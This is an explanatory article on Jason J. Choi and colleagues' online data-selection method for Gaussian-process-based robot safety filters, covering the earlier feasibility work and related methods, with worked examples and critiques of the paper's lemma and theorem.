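# Jason J. Choi and colleagues on choosing data online for learned robot safety filters

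## How a safety filter learns from data, and why more data slow it down (2020–2021)

A safety filter is a layer of software between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller sends a command many times a second, and the filter passes it on if it satisfies a safety constraint or replaces it with the closest command that does. Engineers can then design the controller for performance and leave safety to the filter. But the filter has to predict what each command will do, so it needs equations of the robot's motion, and those equations are never quite right. A data-driven safety filter corrects them with measurements from the robot.

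*Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) addresses a practical problem with such filters, which is that the correction takes longer to compute as the amount of data grows. Jason J. Choi, Fernando Castañeda and Wonsuhk Jung are equal first authors. Choi says he finished his doctorate in mechanical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025, and UCLA Samueli, the engineering school of the University of California, Los Angeles, lists him as an assistant professor from November of that year. The filter that the 2023 paper speeds up comes from two earlier papers by the Berkeley group, and the slowdown is easiest to understand by starting with the case where the equations are right.

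### The filter when the model is right

The group works with robots whose motion has the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state (for example, positions and velocities), ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command, such as a motor torque or a voltage. The function f describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and g describes how strongly the command affects that change. Most mechanical systems fit this form, which engineers call control-affine.

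The designer expresses safety through a certificate function C, which assigns one number to each state. When C is a control barrier function (CBF), the safe states are those where C(x) is not negative, and every command has to satisfy

Ċ(x, u) + γ(C(x)) ≥ 0,

where Ċ is the rate at which C changes under the command and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set C is large, so the condition allows it to fall quickly. Near the boundary the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at the boundary itself C may not fall at all. A robot that obeys the condition at every moment therefore never leaves the safe set.

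The counterpart for stability is the control Lyapunov function (CLF). It measures something like distance from a target state, and its condition requires that distance to shrink. With its sign reversed, a CLF satisfies an inequality of the same form as the one above, so the same design works for both a car that must keep its distance and a walking robot that must not fall over.

At each control step, the filter finds the u closest to the reference command, in squared distance, among those that satisfy the inequality. Because Ċ depends linearly on u, this small optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. If the reference command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

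A cart on a straight track illustrates the mechanism. Its position x obeys ẋ = bu, where u is the command and b is the motor's strength, and there is a wall at x = 1. With C = 1 − x and γ(C) = C, we get Ċ = −bu, and the condition becomes bu ≤ 1 − x. Suppose the designer believes that b = 1. At x = 0.8, the filter then allows commands up to 0.2. If the motor is really twice as strong, so that b = 2, the correct limit is 0.1, and the filter will pass a command of 0.2 that breaks the constraint.

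A cart can break the constraint without hitting the wall, because the inequality limits only how fast the cart approaches. A cart driven at the mistaken limit closes the gap twice as fast as it should, but it still slows down as it nears the wall and never crosses it. Other errors can make it cross. If the track tilts so that the cart rolls forward at 0.1 with no command, a filter whose model omits the tilt allows a command of zero at x = 1, and the cart rolls through the wall.

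In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) simulated a less artificial case, adaptive cruise control. A car aimed for 24 metres per second behind another travelling at 14, and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds' worth of travel behind it. The filter's equations used half the true values of the car's mass and rolling resistance. After about seven seconds the gap fell below the limit.

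### Learning one number instead of the dynamics

The designer's imperfect equations are the nominal model. The filter does not need to know everything that is wrong with them. It uses the model for one purpose, to predict Ċ, so the only error that matters to it is

Δ(x, u) = true Ċ(x, u) − nominal Ċ(x, u).

This is the model error term. For the cart with the strong motor, the nominal rate is −u and the true rate is −2u, so Δ = −u. Adding Δ to the nominal rate gives the true constraint.

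Δ can be estimated from trajectories, though no sensor measures it directly. Each measurement uses the states at two moments a short time h apart and the command applied between them. The change in C divided by h approximates the true rate, and subtracting the nominal rate at the midpoint of the two states gives a measurement of Δ. For example, if the cart starts at 0.8 and receives a command of 0.1 for a hundredth of a second, it moves to 0.802 and C falls from 0.2 to 0.198, a rate of −0.2. The nominal model predicted −0.1, so the measured error is −0.1, which matches the true error, −u.

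Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems* for learning this scalar, Δ, directly, whereas earlier methods of the same family had learned f and g. One of their test systems is a simplified vehicle with five state variables and two inputs. Its f has five components and its g has ten, so learning the dynamics means learning up to fifteen functions rather than the single function Δ.

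The saving has limits. Δ still depends on the full state and the full command, so the data have to cover the same range of states and commands as before. Δ is also specific to one certificate function C, so a designer who changes C has to recompute every measurement from the stored trajectories and fit the error again.

### A prediction with an error bar

In 2020 Choi, Castañeda, Tomlin and Sreenath used reinforcement learning to learn the same kind of error. Neural networks often work well for this, but it is hard to establish how far to trust a given prediction, and a safety filter needs that information. The group then turned to Gaussian process (GP) regression, which returns an uncertainty with each prediction.

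A GP starts from a kernel, a function k that sets how strongly the values of Δ at two points are related. Points with a high kernel value should have similar errors. Given N measurements, stacked in a vector z, the prediction at a new point has mean and variance

μ = zᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k\*

σ² = k\*\* − k\*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k\*.

K is the N-by-N table of kernel values between all pairs of data points, k\* is the list of kernel values between the new point and each data point, k\*\* is the new point's kernel value with itself, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded errors. The variance is k\*\*, the uncertainty before any data, minus the uncertainty that the data have removed. Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance depends on the locations of the data points but not on the measured values z.

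An off-the-shelf kernel would ignore something the designer already knows, which is that Δ depends linearly on the command, apart from a constant part. Castañeda and colleagues therefore built the "affine dot product" kernel in their 2020 paper. For a robot with one input it reads

k((x, u), (x′, u′)) = k_f(x, x′) + u u′ k_g(x, x′),

with one ordinary kernel, k_f, for the part of the error that is there whatever the command, and another, k_g, for the part that scales with it. Each further input adds one more term. With this kernel the mean μ is linear in u (plus a constant) and the variance σ² is quadratic in u, at any given state.

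The part that scales with the command was new in 2020. According to Castañeda and colleagues, most earlier GP methods for such constraints assumed that the command did not affect the error. For the cart with the strong motor, that assumption leaves out the entire error. It is also a poor assumption for any machine whose mass is uncertain, because mass determines how much a given force accelerates the machine.

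The data have to vary in the command as well as the state. If every recorded command on the cart were 0.1, the measured error of −0.1 could come from a motor twice as strong as expected or from a steady backward rate in C that doesn't depend on the command. No regression method can distinguish the two from those records. The GP's variance at least reflects this ambiguity, because it is large for commands unlike the recorded ones.

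### From error bar to constraint

The filter treats the error bar as a margin. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error lies within βσ of the predicted mean, for some constant β. Then the lowest plausible value of Δ is μ − βσ, and the filter uses that value in the constraint:

nominal Ċ(x, u) + μ(x, u) − βσ(x, u) + γ(C(x)) ≥ 0.

As before, the filter picks the command closest to the reference among those that satisfy this constraint. The 2020 paper set up the problem for stability alone, which reverses the signs and adds the margin to the rate. The 2021 paper added the safety constraint and gave it priority, so the filter may relax the stability constraint, but not the safety constraint, when the two conflict.

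Suppose for simplicity that only the cart's motor strength is uncertain, that k_g equals 1 at the state in question, and that β = 2. With no data, μ is zero and σ equals the size of the command, so at x = 0.8 the filter allows forward commands up to about 0.067. Adding the single measurement from above, with a noise level of 0.01, changes the mean to about −0.99u, shrinks σ to about a tenth of the command, and raises the limit to 0.091. The correct limit is 0.1, so one data point removes most of the excess caution while keeping the filter on the safe side.

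The kernel also helps here because it makes σ² quadratic in u. σ is then the length of a vector that depends linearly on u, and the constraint requires this length to be at most another linear expression. This is a second-order cone constraint, so the whole problem is a second-order cone program (SOCP). SOCPs are convex, so they have no false minima in which a solver could get stuck, and modern solvers handle them fast enough for real-time control. A general kernel would not guarantee these properties.

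In the cruise-control simulation, the learned filter used 189 data points to keep the gap above its limit, and it closely matched a filter that had the true equations. The 2020 paper reports similar results for an inverted pendulum whose nominal mass was half its true mass. Both tests were simulations of small systems, with errors the researchers had introduced themselves.

How much the probability 1 − δ is worth depends on β. Castañeda and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, give the formula

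β = √(2η² + 300 κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)),

where κ measures how much N + 1 data points could reveal about the function and η is a bound on how irregular Δ can be, as measured by the kernel. The theorem behind it requires that each part of Δ belong to the family of functions its kernel generates, that the noise average to zero and stay within a known bound, and that the commands come from a bounded set. Under those conditions one probability covers all states and commands together, so the risk does not accumulate from step to step.

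But η is a property of the unknown function. According to the 2020 paper, trial and error is enough to find it in practice. The formula is also very conservative. With 425 data points (the number in the pendulum test), δ = 0.05 and κ as low as 1, β is at least 470. On the cart, with its one measurement, a β that large would cut the permitted command from 0.091 to about 0.004.

Choi and colleagues do not tie the 2023 method to this formula. They assume that the designer has chosen a valid β by some method. In their experiments, they set β and adjusted the kernel's parameters by checking whether the bound held on the training data with δ = 0.01. This is a sensible way to tune a controller, but it is weaker than the theorem because a bound that holds at the recorded points may fail where the robot has not yet been. The guarantee also requires a certificate function that is valid for the real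 robot, and it applies only when the SOCP is feasible, meaning that at least one command satisfies the constraint.

### What each data point costs

More data shrink σ, which makes the filter less restrictive, but they also make σ slower to compute. Both GP formulas contain the inverse of an N-by-N matrix, which takes time of order N³ to compute. This doesn't slow the filter while the robot is moving, because the matrix depends only on the recorded data and a computer can invert it beforehand. The mean is also quick to compute, because the product of z with the inverse is a fixed list of N numbers and each new prediction needs only a weighted sum of them.

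The same shortcut doesn't work for the variance, because the list k\* appears on both sides of the inverse and changes with the robot's state. The filter has to multiply the full matrix by a new list at every control step, which takes time of order N². With ten times as much data, it has to do a hundred times as much work in the same few milliseconds.

The early tests hardly show this slowdown. In the 2020 paper, the pendulum filter averaged 9.1 milliseconds per step with 425 data points, and the vehicle filter averaged 10.3 milliseconds with 961, although its matrix was about five times larger. At that size, most of the time is probably spent solving the SOCP, which takes equally long however many data points there are. Even so, the slowest vehicle step took 20.4 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 20 milliseconds between commands.

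Larger robots have more state variables, so they need more data to bring σ down wherever they might go. Their fast dynamics also call for more frequent commands, which leaves less time to process that data. With 10,000 data points, the inverse matrix has 100 million entries, about 800 megabytes in double precision, and the processor has to work through all of them before each command.

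## When the learned filter has a solution (2021–2023)

The learned filter's guarantee holds only while its SOCP is feasible. With exact equations and an unlimited motor, a large enough command in the right direction satisfies the constraint as long as the command affects Ċ at all. But the learned filter's SOCP can be infeasible even with an unlimited motor and a single constraint, because the margin βσ also grows with the command.

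Separating the terms that depend on the command from those that don't turns the constraint into

βσ(x, u) ≤ v + w·u.

Here w is the estimated safe direction, the input direction that raises C fastest according to the learned mean, and w·u is the amount that the command u is predicted to add to Ċ. The term v is the predicted Ċ with no command, plus γ(C).

The cart on the tilted track rolls towards the wall at 0.1 when the command is zero. This time the designer knows about the tilt but is unsure of the motor's strength, which the nominal model puts at 1. With γ(C) = C = 1 − x, this gives v = 0.9 − x and w = −1. Without data and with β = 2, the margin is twice the size of the command. At x = 0.8 the filter accepts any command from −0.1 to about 0.033, including zero. Beyond x = 0.9, v is negative, so the cart has to push backwards. A backward push of size a adds a to the right-hand side but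 adds 2a to the margin on the left. Pushing harder therefore increases the shortfall, and the filter has no solution.

### Limits on the command, and a backup

More data fixes this kind of infeasibility. After one measurement like the one in the previous section, the filter accepts any backward push of at least 0.056 at the wall. Given the motor's true strength of 2, a push of 0.05 would be enough.

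Motor limits are the second cause of infeasibility. If the cart's motor can't push harder than 0.05, a safe command exists, but the filter rejects it because covering the remaining uncertainty would take a slightly harder push than the motor can deliver.

Choi and colleagues say it is often impossible to eliminate infeasibility entirely on real robots. When it occurs, their filter applies a backup input, which is the permitted command that minimises

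βσ(x, u) − w·u.

This is the command that comes closest to satisfying the constraint (v is missing because no command can change it). The problem always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe.

On the cart with the limited motor, the backup input is a full push backwards, which is correct. On the cart with no data, the backup input is zero. The expression equals a for a backward push of size a and 3a for a forward push of the same size, so doing nothing minimises the violation. The cart then rolls through the wall, and because its motor stayed off, the filter gets no data about the motor. The backup is therefore a sensible choice only when the data are nearly sufficient.

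### The eigenvalue test (2021)

How much data is sufficient? The answer of Castañeda and colleagues in 2021 starts from the way the variance depends on the command:

σ² = Σ_f + 2Σ_fu·u + uᵀΣ_u u.

Σ_f is the uncertainty about the part of the error that does not depend on the command. The matrix Σ_u describes the uncertainty about the command's effect in every input direction. Σ_fu is the covariance between the two.

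Let λ† be the smallest eigenvalue of

β²Σ_u − wwᵀ.

If λ† is negative, the SOCP is feasible. For any unit direction e, multiplying this matrix by e on both sides gives the square of the rate at which the margin eventually grows along e, minus the square of the rate at which the command improves Ċ along e. A negative eigenvalue therefore means that in at least one direction, Ċ eventually improves faster than the margin grows. A large enough command in that direction makes up for any negative v and any Σ_f, however large, so the eigenvector gives the filter a usable safe direction.

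For the cart, λ† is 4 − 1 = 3 without data and about −3.9 after one measurement. The matrix has only as many rows as the robot has inputs, so once Σ_u is known, the test takes almost no time.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. At x = 0.8 the cart's filter had solutions even though λ† was 3. Those solutions formed a short interval around zero, whereas with a negative λ† they continue indefinitely in the safe direction. Castañeda and colleagues also give an exact criterion. It begins with the inequality

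[v w] Σ⁻¹ [v w]ᵀ ≥ β²,

where Σ is the full matrix built from Σ_f, Σ_fu and Σ_u. That inequality is necessary in every case. If λ† is positive, a further inequality has to rule out commands that satisfy the constraint only after one squares both sides, and the borderline case λ† = 0 has its own version.

The data for their cruise-control simulation came from repeated drives. On the first drive, the car used the nominal filter until it broke the distance constraint. Each later drive used the learned filter with all the data collected so far, and was set to stop if the SOCP became infeasible or the car became unsafe. With δ = 0.05, these drives only stopped early because the SOCP became infeasible. The feasible region grew from drive to drive, and the car completed the seventh. Each step took 7.4 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

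Encouragingly, the filter became infeasible before its predictions led the car into danger. But a car on a road can't be halted at that moment the way a simulation can. The learning also began with a violation, which is a risky way to obtain data from a real vehicle.

### Measuring before the constraint matters (2022)

A robot that records data only while doing its normal job may learn little about the commands it needs in an emergency. The cruise-control car spends most of its time accelerating towards its target speed, so its data describe acceleration well but braking poorly. While the road ahead is clear, the SOCP remains feasible because a command near zero satisfies the constraint. When the car closes in on the one in front, v turns negative and the filter needs braking data that the car hasn't collected.

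In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022) use λ† as a warning of this. Their algorithm computes λ† at every step and applies the SOCP's command as long as λ† stays below a threshold slightly under zero. When λ† reaches the threshold, the algorithm instead applies a command along the safe direction given by the eigenvector and adds the result to the data. It also records ordinary measurements at regular intervals so that the filter doesn't become needlessly cautious.

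In simulation, the car started with no data, travelling at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind the other car, and the algorithm kept it safe. With the regular measurements alone, λ† soon became positive, and the SOCP had no solution once the constraint became active. In the successful run, the car occasionally braked on an open road just to collect data on how its brakes worked. This test braking disappeared when the researchers supplied informative data beforehand.

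The accompanying theorem concludes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never leaves the safe set for as long as its equations of motion have a unique solution. Besides the conditions behind β, it assumes that

- C is a valid CBF for the real robot;
- λ† is negative at the start, thanks to a good nominal model or a few initial measurements;
- the command affects Ċ directly at every state, and the estimate w never becomes zero;
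- a triggered measurement never turns w perpendicular to the direction just tested;
- the functions in the constraints are smooth enough.

The conditions on w are awkward because they concern estimates that the robot forms only while running. The size of the test command is another, unlisted difficulty. A single measurement mixes the effect of the command with the drift error and the noise, and the proof separates them by making the command as large as necessary. A motor with limited output may not be able to produce such a command, and the formula for β itself requires commands from a bounded set. The theorem explains why the method should work, but it doesn't certify a particular robot with particular motors.

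The group expanded this work into a journal article, *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, last revised in September 2024. It includes the 2021 results and reports two simulations. "Recursively feasible" means that the filter's problem continues to have a solution from one step to the next.

Every triggered measurement also enlarges the dataset. Adding a point to the inverse matrix takes time of order N², and Castañeda and colleagues say that a robot whose dataset grows too large for real-time use should apply "smart forgetting". The term comes from *Smart Forgetting for Safe Online Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Umlauft, Beckers and colleagues, 2020), which presents a way to discard data while a controller is running. However, the robot may later return to a place where a discarded point was useful. The 2023 method avoids this problem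 by keeping the full dataset and choosing a new subset at every step.

### Exploring once the filter is infeasible (2025)

The method in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) starts exploring later, when the filter is about to lose its last solution. Its rule comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machine by playing. A standard strategy is to pick the machine with the highest plausible payout, because the gambler then either gets a good payout or learns that the machine doesn't pay well.

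The robot does the same with Ċ. While the filter is feasible, it uses the lowest plausible Ċ. When no command passes, the robot applies the command with the highest plausible Ċ for one sampling interval, takes a measurement, updates the model and tries the filter again. On the tilted cart with no data, the highest plausible Ċ is −0.1 + 3a for a backward push of size a and −0.1 + a for a forward push of the same size. The robot therefore pushes backwards as hard as the motor allows, whereas the backup input of the 2023 paper would do nothing.

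This approach needs neither a useful prior model nor a negative λ† at the start, and it allows for limits on the command. However, some permitted command must always satisfy the true constraint with a margin, and the designer must know how fast the state can change. The filter keeps part of that margin in reserve, so the robot is still some distance from the boundary when the filter becomes infeasible. Safety then depends on collecting enough measurements before the robot covers that distance. As printed, the theorem sets a lower limit on the sampling interval, but the argument works only with an upper limit, which also fits the paper's explanation that sampling should be frequent.

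In their main simulations of a cruise-control car and a quadrotor, Capone and colleagues sampled at a demanding rate, once every hundred-thousandth of a second. By comparison, the vehicle filter of 2020 issued a command every 20 milliseconds. The car recovered a feasible filter after about six seconds and the quadrotor after about two, both without leaving the safe set. In a further 100 runs from different starting states, the method sometimes failed at lower sampling rates, though less often than random exploratory commands did. The 2022 approach of measuring early is therefore attractive for robots that can't sample so fast, and Capone and colleagues suggest exploring before the filter becomes infeasible as an improvement to their method.

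### One direction instead of all of them (2023)

The 2021 test looks for a good direction among all possible ones, and to do so it needs Σ_u, which is the part that takes time of order N² to compute. Choi and colleagues examine only the estimated safe direction w, which comes from the mean and is therefore cheap. Their Lemma 1 states that the SOCP is feasible if, for some positive number α,

βσ(x, αw) < α‖w‖².

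The left-hand side is the margin for the command αw, and the right-hand side is the improvement in Ċ that the command should bring. By the lemma, if the improvement is larger than the margin, a sufficiently large multiple of w satisfies the whole constraint.

Testing only the direction w can miss solutions. Suppose a robot has two inputs that should each raise C at a rate of 1 per unit. The uncertainty per unit is 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, the two errors are independent, and β = 3. Using the second input alone gives an improvement of 1 per unit against a margin of 0.3, so the SOCP is feasible. But w points equally along both inputs, and in that direction the improvement is about 1.4 against a margin of at least 2.1, so the narrower test fails even though λ† is negative. With one input there is only one line to search, so the narrower test does not miss solutions in this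 way.

There is a more serious problem, which is that the lemma is false as stated in the September 2024 revision of the paper. The following counterexample is not from the paper, but it is easy to check by hand. A robot has one input, and both prior variances (for the drift error and for the input's effect) are 1. The dataset contains a single, almost noise-free point at the current state, with u = 1 and a measured error of zero. The nominal gain is 1, so w = 1. Let v = −3 and β = 3. The GP's standard deviation is then

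σ = |1 − u|/√2,

apart from a negligible contribution from the noise.

At u = 1 the uncertainty is practically zero and the improvement is 1, so the lemma's test passes with α = 1. But the filter's constraint is

3|1 − u|/√2 ≤ u − 3.

The right-hand side is negative when u is below 3, and the left-hand side is larger whenever u is at least 3, so no command, however large, satisfies the constraint. If the nominal model is right, u = 3 would have been safe.

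The single measurement shows that the drift error and the input error cancel at u = 1, but not how large either is. The GP's uncertainty is therefore low at that command but rises quickly for larger ones. The proof does not account for this rise because it drops the term containing Σ_fu when it compares the uncertainty at a command with the uncertainty at a multiple of it. When that covariance is negative, as it is here, multiplying the command by some factor can multiply σ by a much larger factor.

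The repair is to let α grow without limit before making the comparison. After dividing both sides by α, the test becomes

β√(wᵀΣ_u w) < ‖w‖²,

and neither Σ_f nor Σ_fu matters any more. This version is sound for a robot without input limits, because it is the 2021 condition applied to the direction w. It correctly rejects the counterexample, where the left-hand side is about 2.1 and the right-hand side is 1. With input limits, neither version guarantees a solution, since the command it relies on may be too large for the motors.

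The error has little effect on the 2023 method, because its selection rule uses the limiting form. It does affect the paper's suggestion to keep adding data points at each step until the test in Lemma 1 passes. In the counterexample, a filter that did this would stop after one point and find no solution. Choi and colleagues used a fixed number of points in their experiments, so their results don't depend on that suggestion. The counterexample applies to the 2024 text. The article that dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists in the 2025 volume of *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* may state the lemma differently.

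## How the method chooses data at each control step (2023)

The test β√(wᵀΣ_u w) < ‖w‖² depends on the data only through w, the estimated safe direction, and wᵀΣ_u w, the uncertainty about how a command along w affects Ċ. At every control step, Choi and colleagues' method therefore looks for the M of the N recorded data points that minimize wᵀΣ_u w at the robot's current state. The filter then solves its SOCP using only those M points. Uncertainty may remain large for other input directions and other states.

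### What a data point is worth

Before any data arrive, the kernel fixes the uncertainty about the effect of w. The chosen points reduce it by

F = qᵀ(K_M + σₙ²I)⁻¹q.

K_M is the table of kernel values between the M chosen points, and q has one entry for each of them. For a robot with one input, the entry for point i is

q_i = w u_i k_g(x, x_i),

where x is the current state, and x_i and u_i are the state and command at which the robot took the measurement. Each further input adds a term of the same form. The aim is to choose the subset with the largest F.

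The filter needs w before it chooses the subset. It can calculate w from the full dataset's mean, which takes little computation once the weights have been prepared. If N is too large for that preparation, the filter can use the subset from the previous control step instead.

Even with w known, nobody can search all the subsets. There are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose 20 points from 180, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. But it becomes easy if the points are uncorrelated and free of noise. F is then the sum of n_i² over the chosen points, where

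n_i = |q_i| / √k_i

and k_i is the kernel value of point i with itself. This is the alignment measure, and in the easy case the best subset consists of the M points with the highest scores.

A point scores well if its state is close to the current one and its command was large and lay along w. Suppose all the component kernels equal 1 and w has length 1. A point whose command is c times w then has n_i² = c²/(1 + c²), which is 0.2 for c = 0.5 and 0.8 for c = 2. The larger command scores higher because the drift error makes up a smaller share of the measurement. The sign of the command makes no difference, so measurements taken while pushing backwards are as useful as those taken while pushing forwards.

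### Why the highest scores are not enough

Robot data are highly correlated, because a robot records many points per second along a continuous path and neighbouring points are nearly identical. An example, which is not from the paper, shows the problem this correlation causes. In this example, a robot has two inputs and took all its measurements at the current state. The component kernels equal 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and w = (1, 0), so the uncertainty to remove is 1.

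- Point A has the command (2, 0) and a score of 0.894.
- Point B has the command (2, 0.1) and a score of 0.894.
- Point D has the command (−1, 0.5) and a score of 0.667.

A alone gives F = 0.798. Adding B raises this only to 0.799, while adding D raises it to 0.974. A measures the drift error plus twice the effect of the first input, and B measures almost exactly the same sum, so the two together barely help separate the drift error from the input's effect. The first input has the opposite sign in D, so subtracting D from A cancels the drift error and leaves mostly the effect of the first input. A filter that picked the two highest scores would still take A and B.

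Choi and colleagues saw the same failure in their two-dimensional test system, where increasing the number of data points chosen by score alone from 40 to 60 barely reduced the uncertainty.

### The algorithm and its cost

Their remedy is to forbid near-duplicates. Before the robot starts, a computer calculates the correlation k_ij/√(k_i k_j) for every pair of points and stores a table of the pairs whose correlation, ignoring its sign, reaches the limit ε. At each control step, Algorithm 1 then does the following:

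1. It computes n_i for all N points, which are the initial candidates.
2. It adds the candidate with the highest score to the subset.
3. It strikes out every candidate that the table lists as correlated with that point.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the subset has M points.

In the example, the correlation is 0.999 between A and B and −0.30 between A and D. With ε = 0.95, the algorithm picks A, removes B and then picks D.

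The selection takes time of order NM, and inverting the subset's matrix takes time of order M³. For N = 10,000 and M = 30, these come to roughly 300,000 and 27,000 operations, compared with 100 million to compute the variance from the full dataset. The total time grows linearly with N as long as M stays small. Once M exceeds √N, which is 100 here, the matrix inversion takes longer than the selection.

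Offline computation still grows as steeply with the dataset size N as before. The correlation table takes time and memory of order N², and preparing the weights for w from the full dataset takes time of order N³. The table needs relatively little memory because each entry is a yes or a no. For 10,000 points it takes up 12.5 megabytes, whereas the inverse matrix for the same dataset takes up 800 megabytes.

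The score rates each point in isolation, but the value of a measurement often depends on what else is in the subset. If the example also included a point E, which the robot recorded with a command of zero, its score would be zero and Algorithm 1 would rank it last. Yet A and E together would give F = 0.995, more than A and D, because E measures the drift error by itself and so shows how much of A's measurement came from the input. A subset with a good variety of commands can separate the drift error from the input's effect without such a point.

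### How much Theorem 1 guarantees

The theoretical support for the algorithm is Theorem 1. It assumes that all pairs in the subset have correlations below ε and that the noise variance satisfies

σₙ² ≤ ε²(M − 1) k_min/(1 − ε),

where k_min is the smallest k_i in the subset. It concludes that

F ≥ (1 − ε)/(1 + ε(M − 2)) · Σn_i².

Removing correlated points enforces the first assumption, and choosing points with high scores makes the right-hand side large. The algorithm therefore raises a lower bound on F rather than F itself.

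The bound is correct but very weak at the settings that Choi and colleagues use. (The calculations in the rest of this discussion of the theorem are not in the paper.) For their two-dimensional system they choose ε = 0.95 and M = 20, which makes the fraction in front of the sum about 0.0028. Even if all 20 points had the same high score n, the bound would be only 0.055n². The first point alone gives almost n² when the noise is small, and adding points never reduces F. For any ε above one half, the bound is lower than the value the best single point gives without noise.

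Most of the bound's weakness comes from the noise condition. At ε = 0.95 and M = 20, the condition allows a noise variance 343 times k_min, and the bound has to cover that case. If the noise is negligible, the same argument gives the fraction 1/(1 + ε(M − 1)), or about 0.052, which is nearly twenty times better. An appendix gives a version with no noise condition, but it reduces the scores, which loosens the bound further.

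The algorithm also does not always maximise the sum in the theorem. Suppose that the only candidates are three points with n² of 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and that the first is correlated above ε with both of the others, which are not correlated above ε with each other. The algorithm takes the first point and removes the other two, so it ends with one point and a sum of 1 instead of two points and a sum of 1.8. At ε = 0.95 the loss is usually harmless, since two near-duplicates of the same point mostly repeat each other's information, but at lower limits it can matter. The claim in the paper's conclusion that the algorithm is optimal with respect to the lower bound is therefore too strong, and the case for the method has to rest on its performance in tests.

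### What selection does to the safety guarantee

Using a new subset at every step also affects whether β is valid. An error bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for one fixed dataset does not necessarily hold for every subset the algorithm might pick. The choice also depends on the measured errors, because w does, so the algorithm could select points with misleading noise. Choi and colleagues assume a valid β, which for their filter must be valid for all these subsets.

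A variant of the filter would not need this assumption. It would take the mean μ from the full dataset and use the subset only for the margin βσ. With the kernel fixed, removing data never makes σ smaller, so the subset's margin is at least as wide as the full dataset's. If the bound holds for the full dataset, it therefore also holds with the margin from any subset the algorithm selects. The filter may already compute the full mean to find w. This variant is not part of Algorithm 1, and it cannot be used when N is too large for the offline preparation.

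### Setting ε and M

At ε = 1 the algorithm picks the points with the highest scores, and at ε = 0 it rejects points with any correlation. Finding the best value in between is as hard as the original selection problem. Choi and colleagues suggest plotting a histogram of the squared correlations in the dataset and choosing an ε that a reasonable share of the pairs satisfies. They had a more specific reason for their choice in the two-dimensional system, whose data include dense clusters in which every pair of points has a correlation of at least 0.95, so this limit allows at most one point from each cluster.

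The best ε also depends on the noise. The researchers added random errors of increasing size to the data from the two-dimensional system, refitted the GP each time, and ran the selection with M = 40 and a range of values for ε. They scored each subset by F divided by the prior variance, averaged over many states. The best ε tended to increase with the noise.

In the example with A, B and D, raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 5 gives F = 0.53 for A and B together and 0.49 for A and D. B, the near-duplicate of A, is now the better partner because averaging two similar measurements cancels some of the noise. The experiment somewhat overstates the effect at each noise level because the researchers set the GP's noise variance to a², while the added errors were uniform between −a and a and so had a variance of only a²/3. The trend is still in the expected direction.

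For M, which Choi and colleagues fix in advance, the main constraint is the time available between commands.

### Other ways to choose or compress the data

The obvious alternative is to maximise F greedily, adding whichever point raises it most. In the example, this picks A and then E, the pair that Algorithm 1 misses. Choi and colleagues estimate that it takes order NM³ operations and found it too slow to run online, even with known shortcuts. For N = 10,000 and M = 30, that is 270 million operations, more than the full variance needs. The same greedy method can run in order NM² operations, or about 9 million, if the program stores each candidate's remaining variance and its remaining covariance with the target direction, and updates both after every pick. That is still slower than Algorithm 1, but it might be fast enough to be worth testing on a robot.

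In *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (2005), Guestrin, Krause and Singh studied the related problem of placing sensors to maximise mutual information. They proved that it is NP-complete and gave a fast greedy approximation that comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the optimum. Their proof uses diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor adds less the more sensors there already are. F does not have this property, since point E adds nothing on its own but 0.197 once A is in the subset. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to F.

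Another simple option, taking the recorded points nearest to the current state and command, has several problems. The command isn't available until the filter has solved the SOCP, and it isn't obvious how to weigh a difference in state against a difference in command. Nearest neighbours also tend to be near-duplicates, which is the same weakness as ranking by n_i.

Sparse GPs summarise the full dataset beforehand, often through a small set of representative "inducing" points, rather than selecting data at each step. They are meant to predict well everywhere. In *Random Features Approximation for Control-Affine Systems*, Kazemian, Sattar and Dean (2024) instead approximate the affine dot product kernel with a limited number of random functions, so the computation needed for a prediction depends on the number of functions and not on N. They tested this with certificate functions on a simulated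 double pendulum. Such a summary uses part of its limited capacity on states and input directions that the filter may never need, but it has no correlation table to maintain.

Online GPs keep the dataset within a fixed budget by deleting redundant points. *Comparison of Data Reduction Criteria for Online Gaussian Processes* (2025) compares rules for choosing which points to delete, using benchmark functions and real datasets. Unlike Algorithm 1, deletion saves memory as well as time, but it is permanent.

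In *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control* (2020), Lederer, Capone and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich had already tied the value of data to control. They introduced the ρ-gap, which compares the density of data around a state with the density needed to certify the controller there. *The Impact of Data on the Stability of Learning-Based Control* (2020), by the same group, extended the ρ-gap to a wider class of systems and used it to select data. The group divided a reference trajectory into ten time intervals and greedily chose 10 of 100 points for each. In 100 simulated runs, using these subsets instead of the full dataset cut prediction time from 437 to 45 microseconds and mean squared tracking error from 0.00115 to 0.00016. Subsets chosen for their mutual information with the reference trajectory had the second-lowest error, 0.00038.

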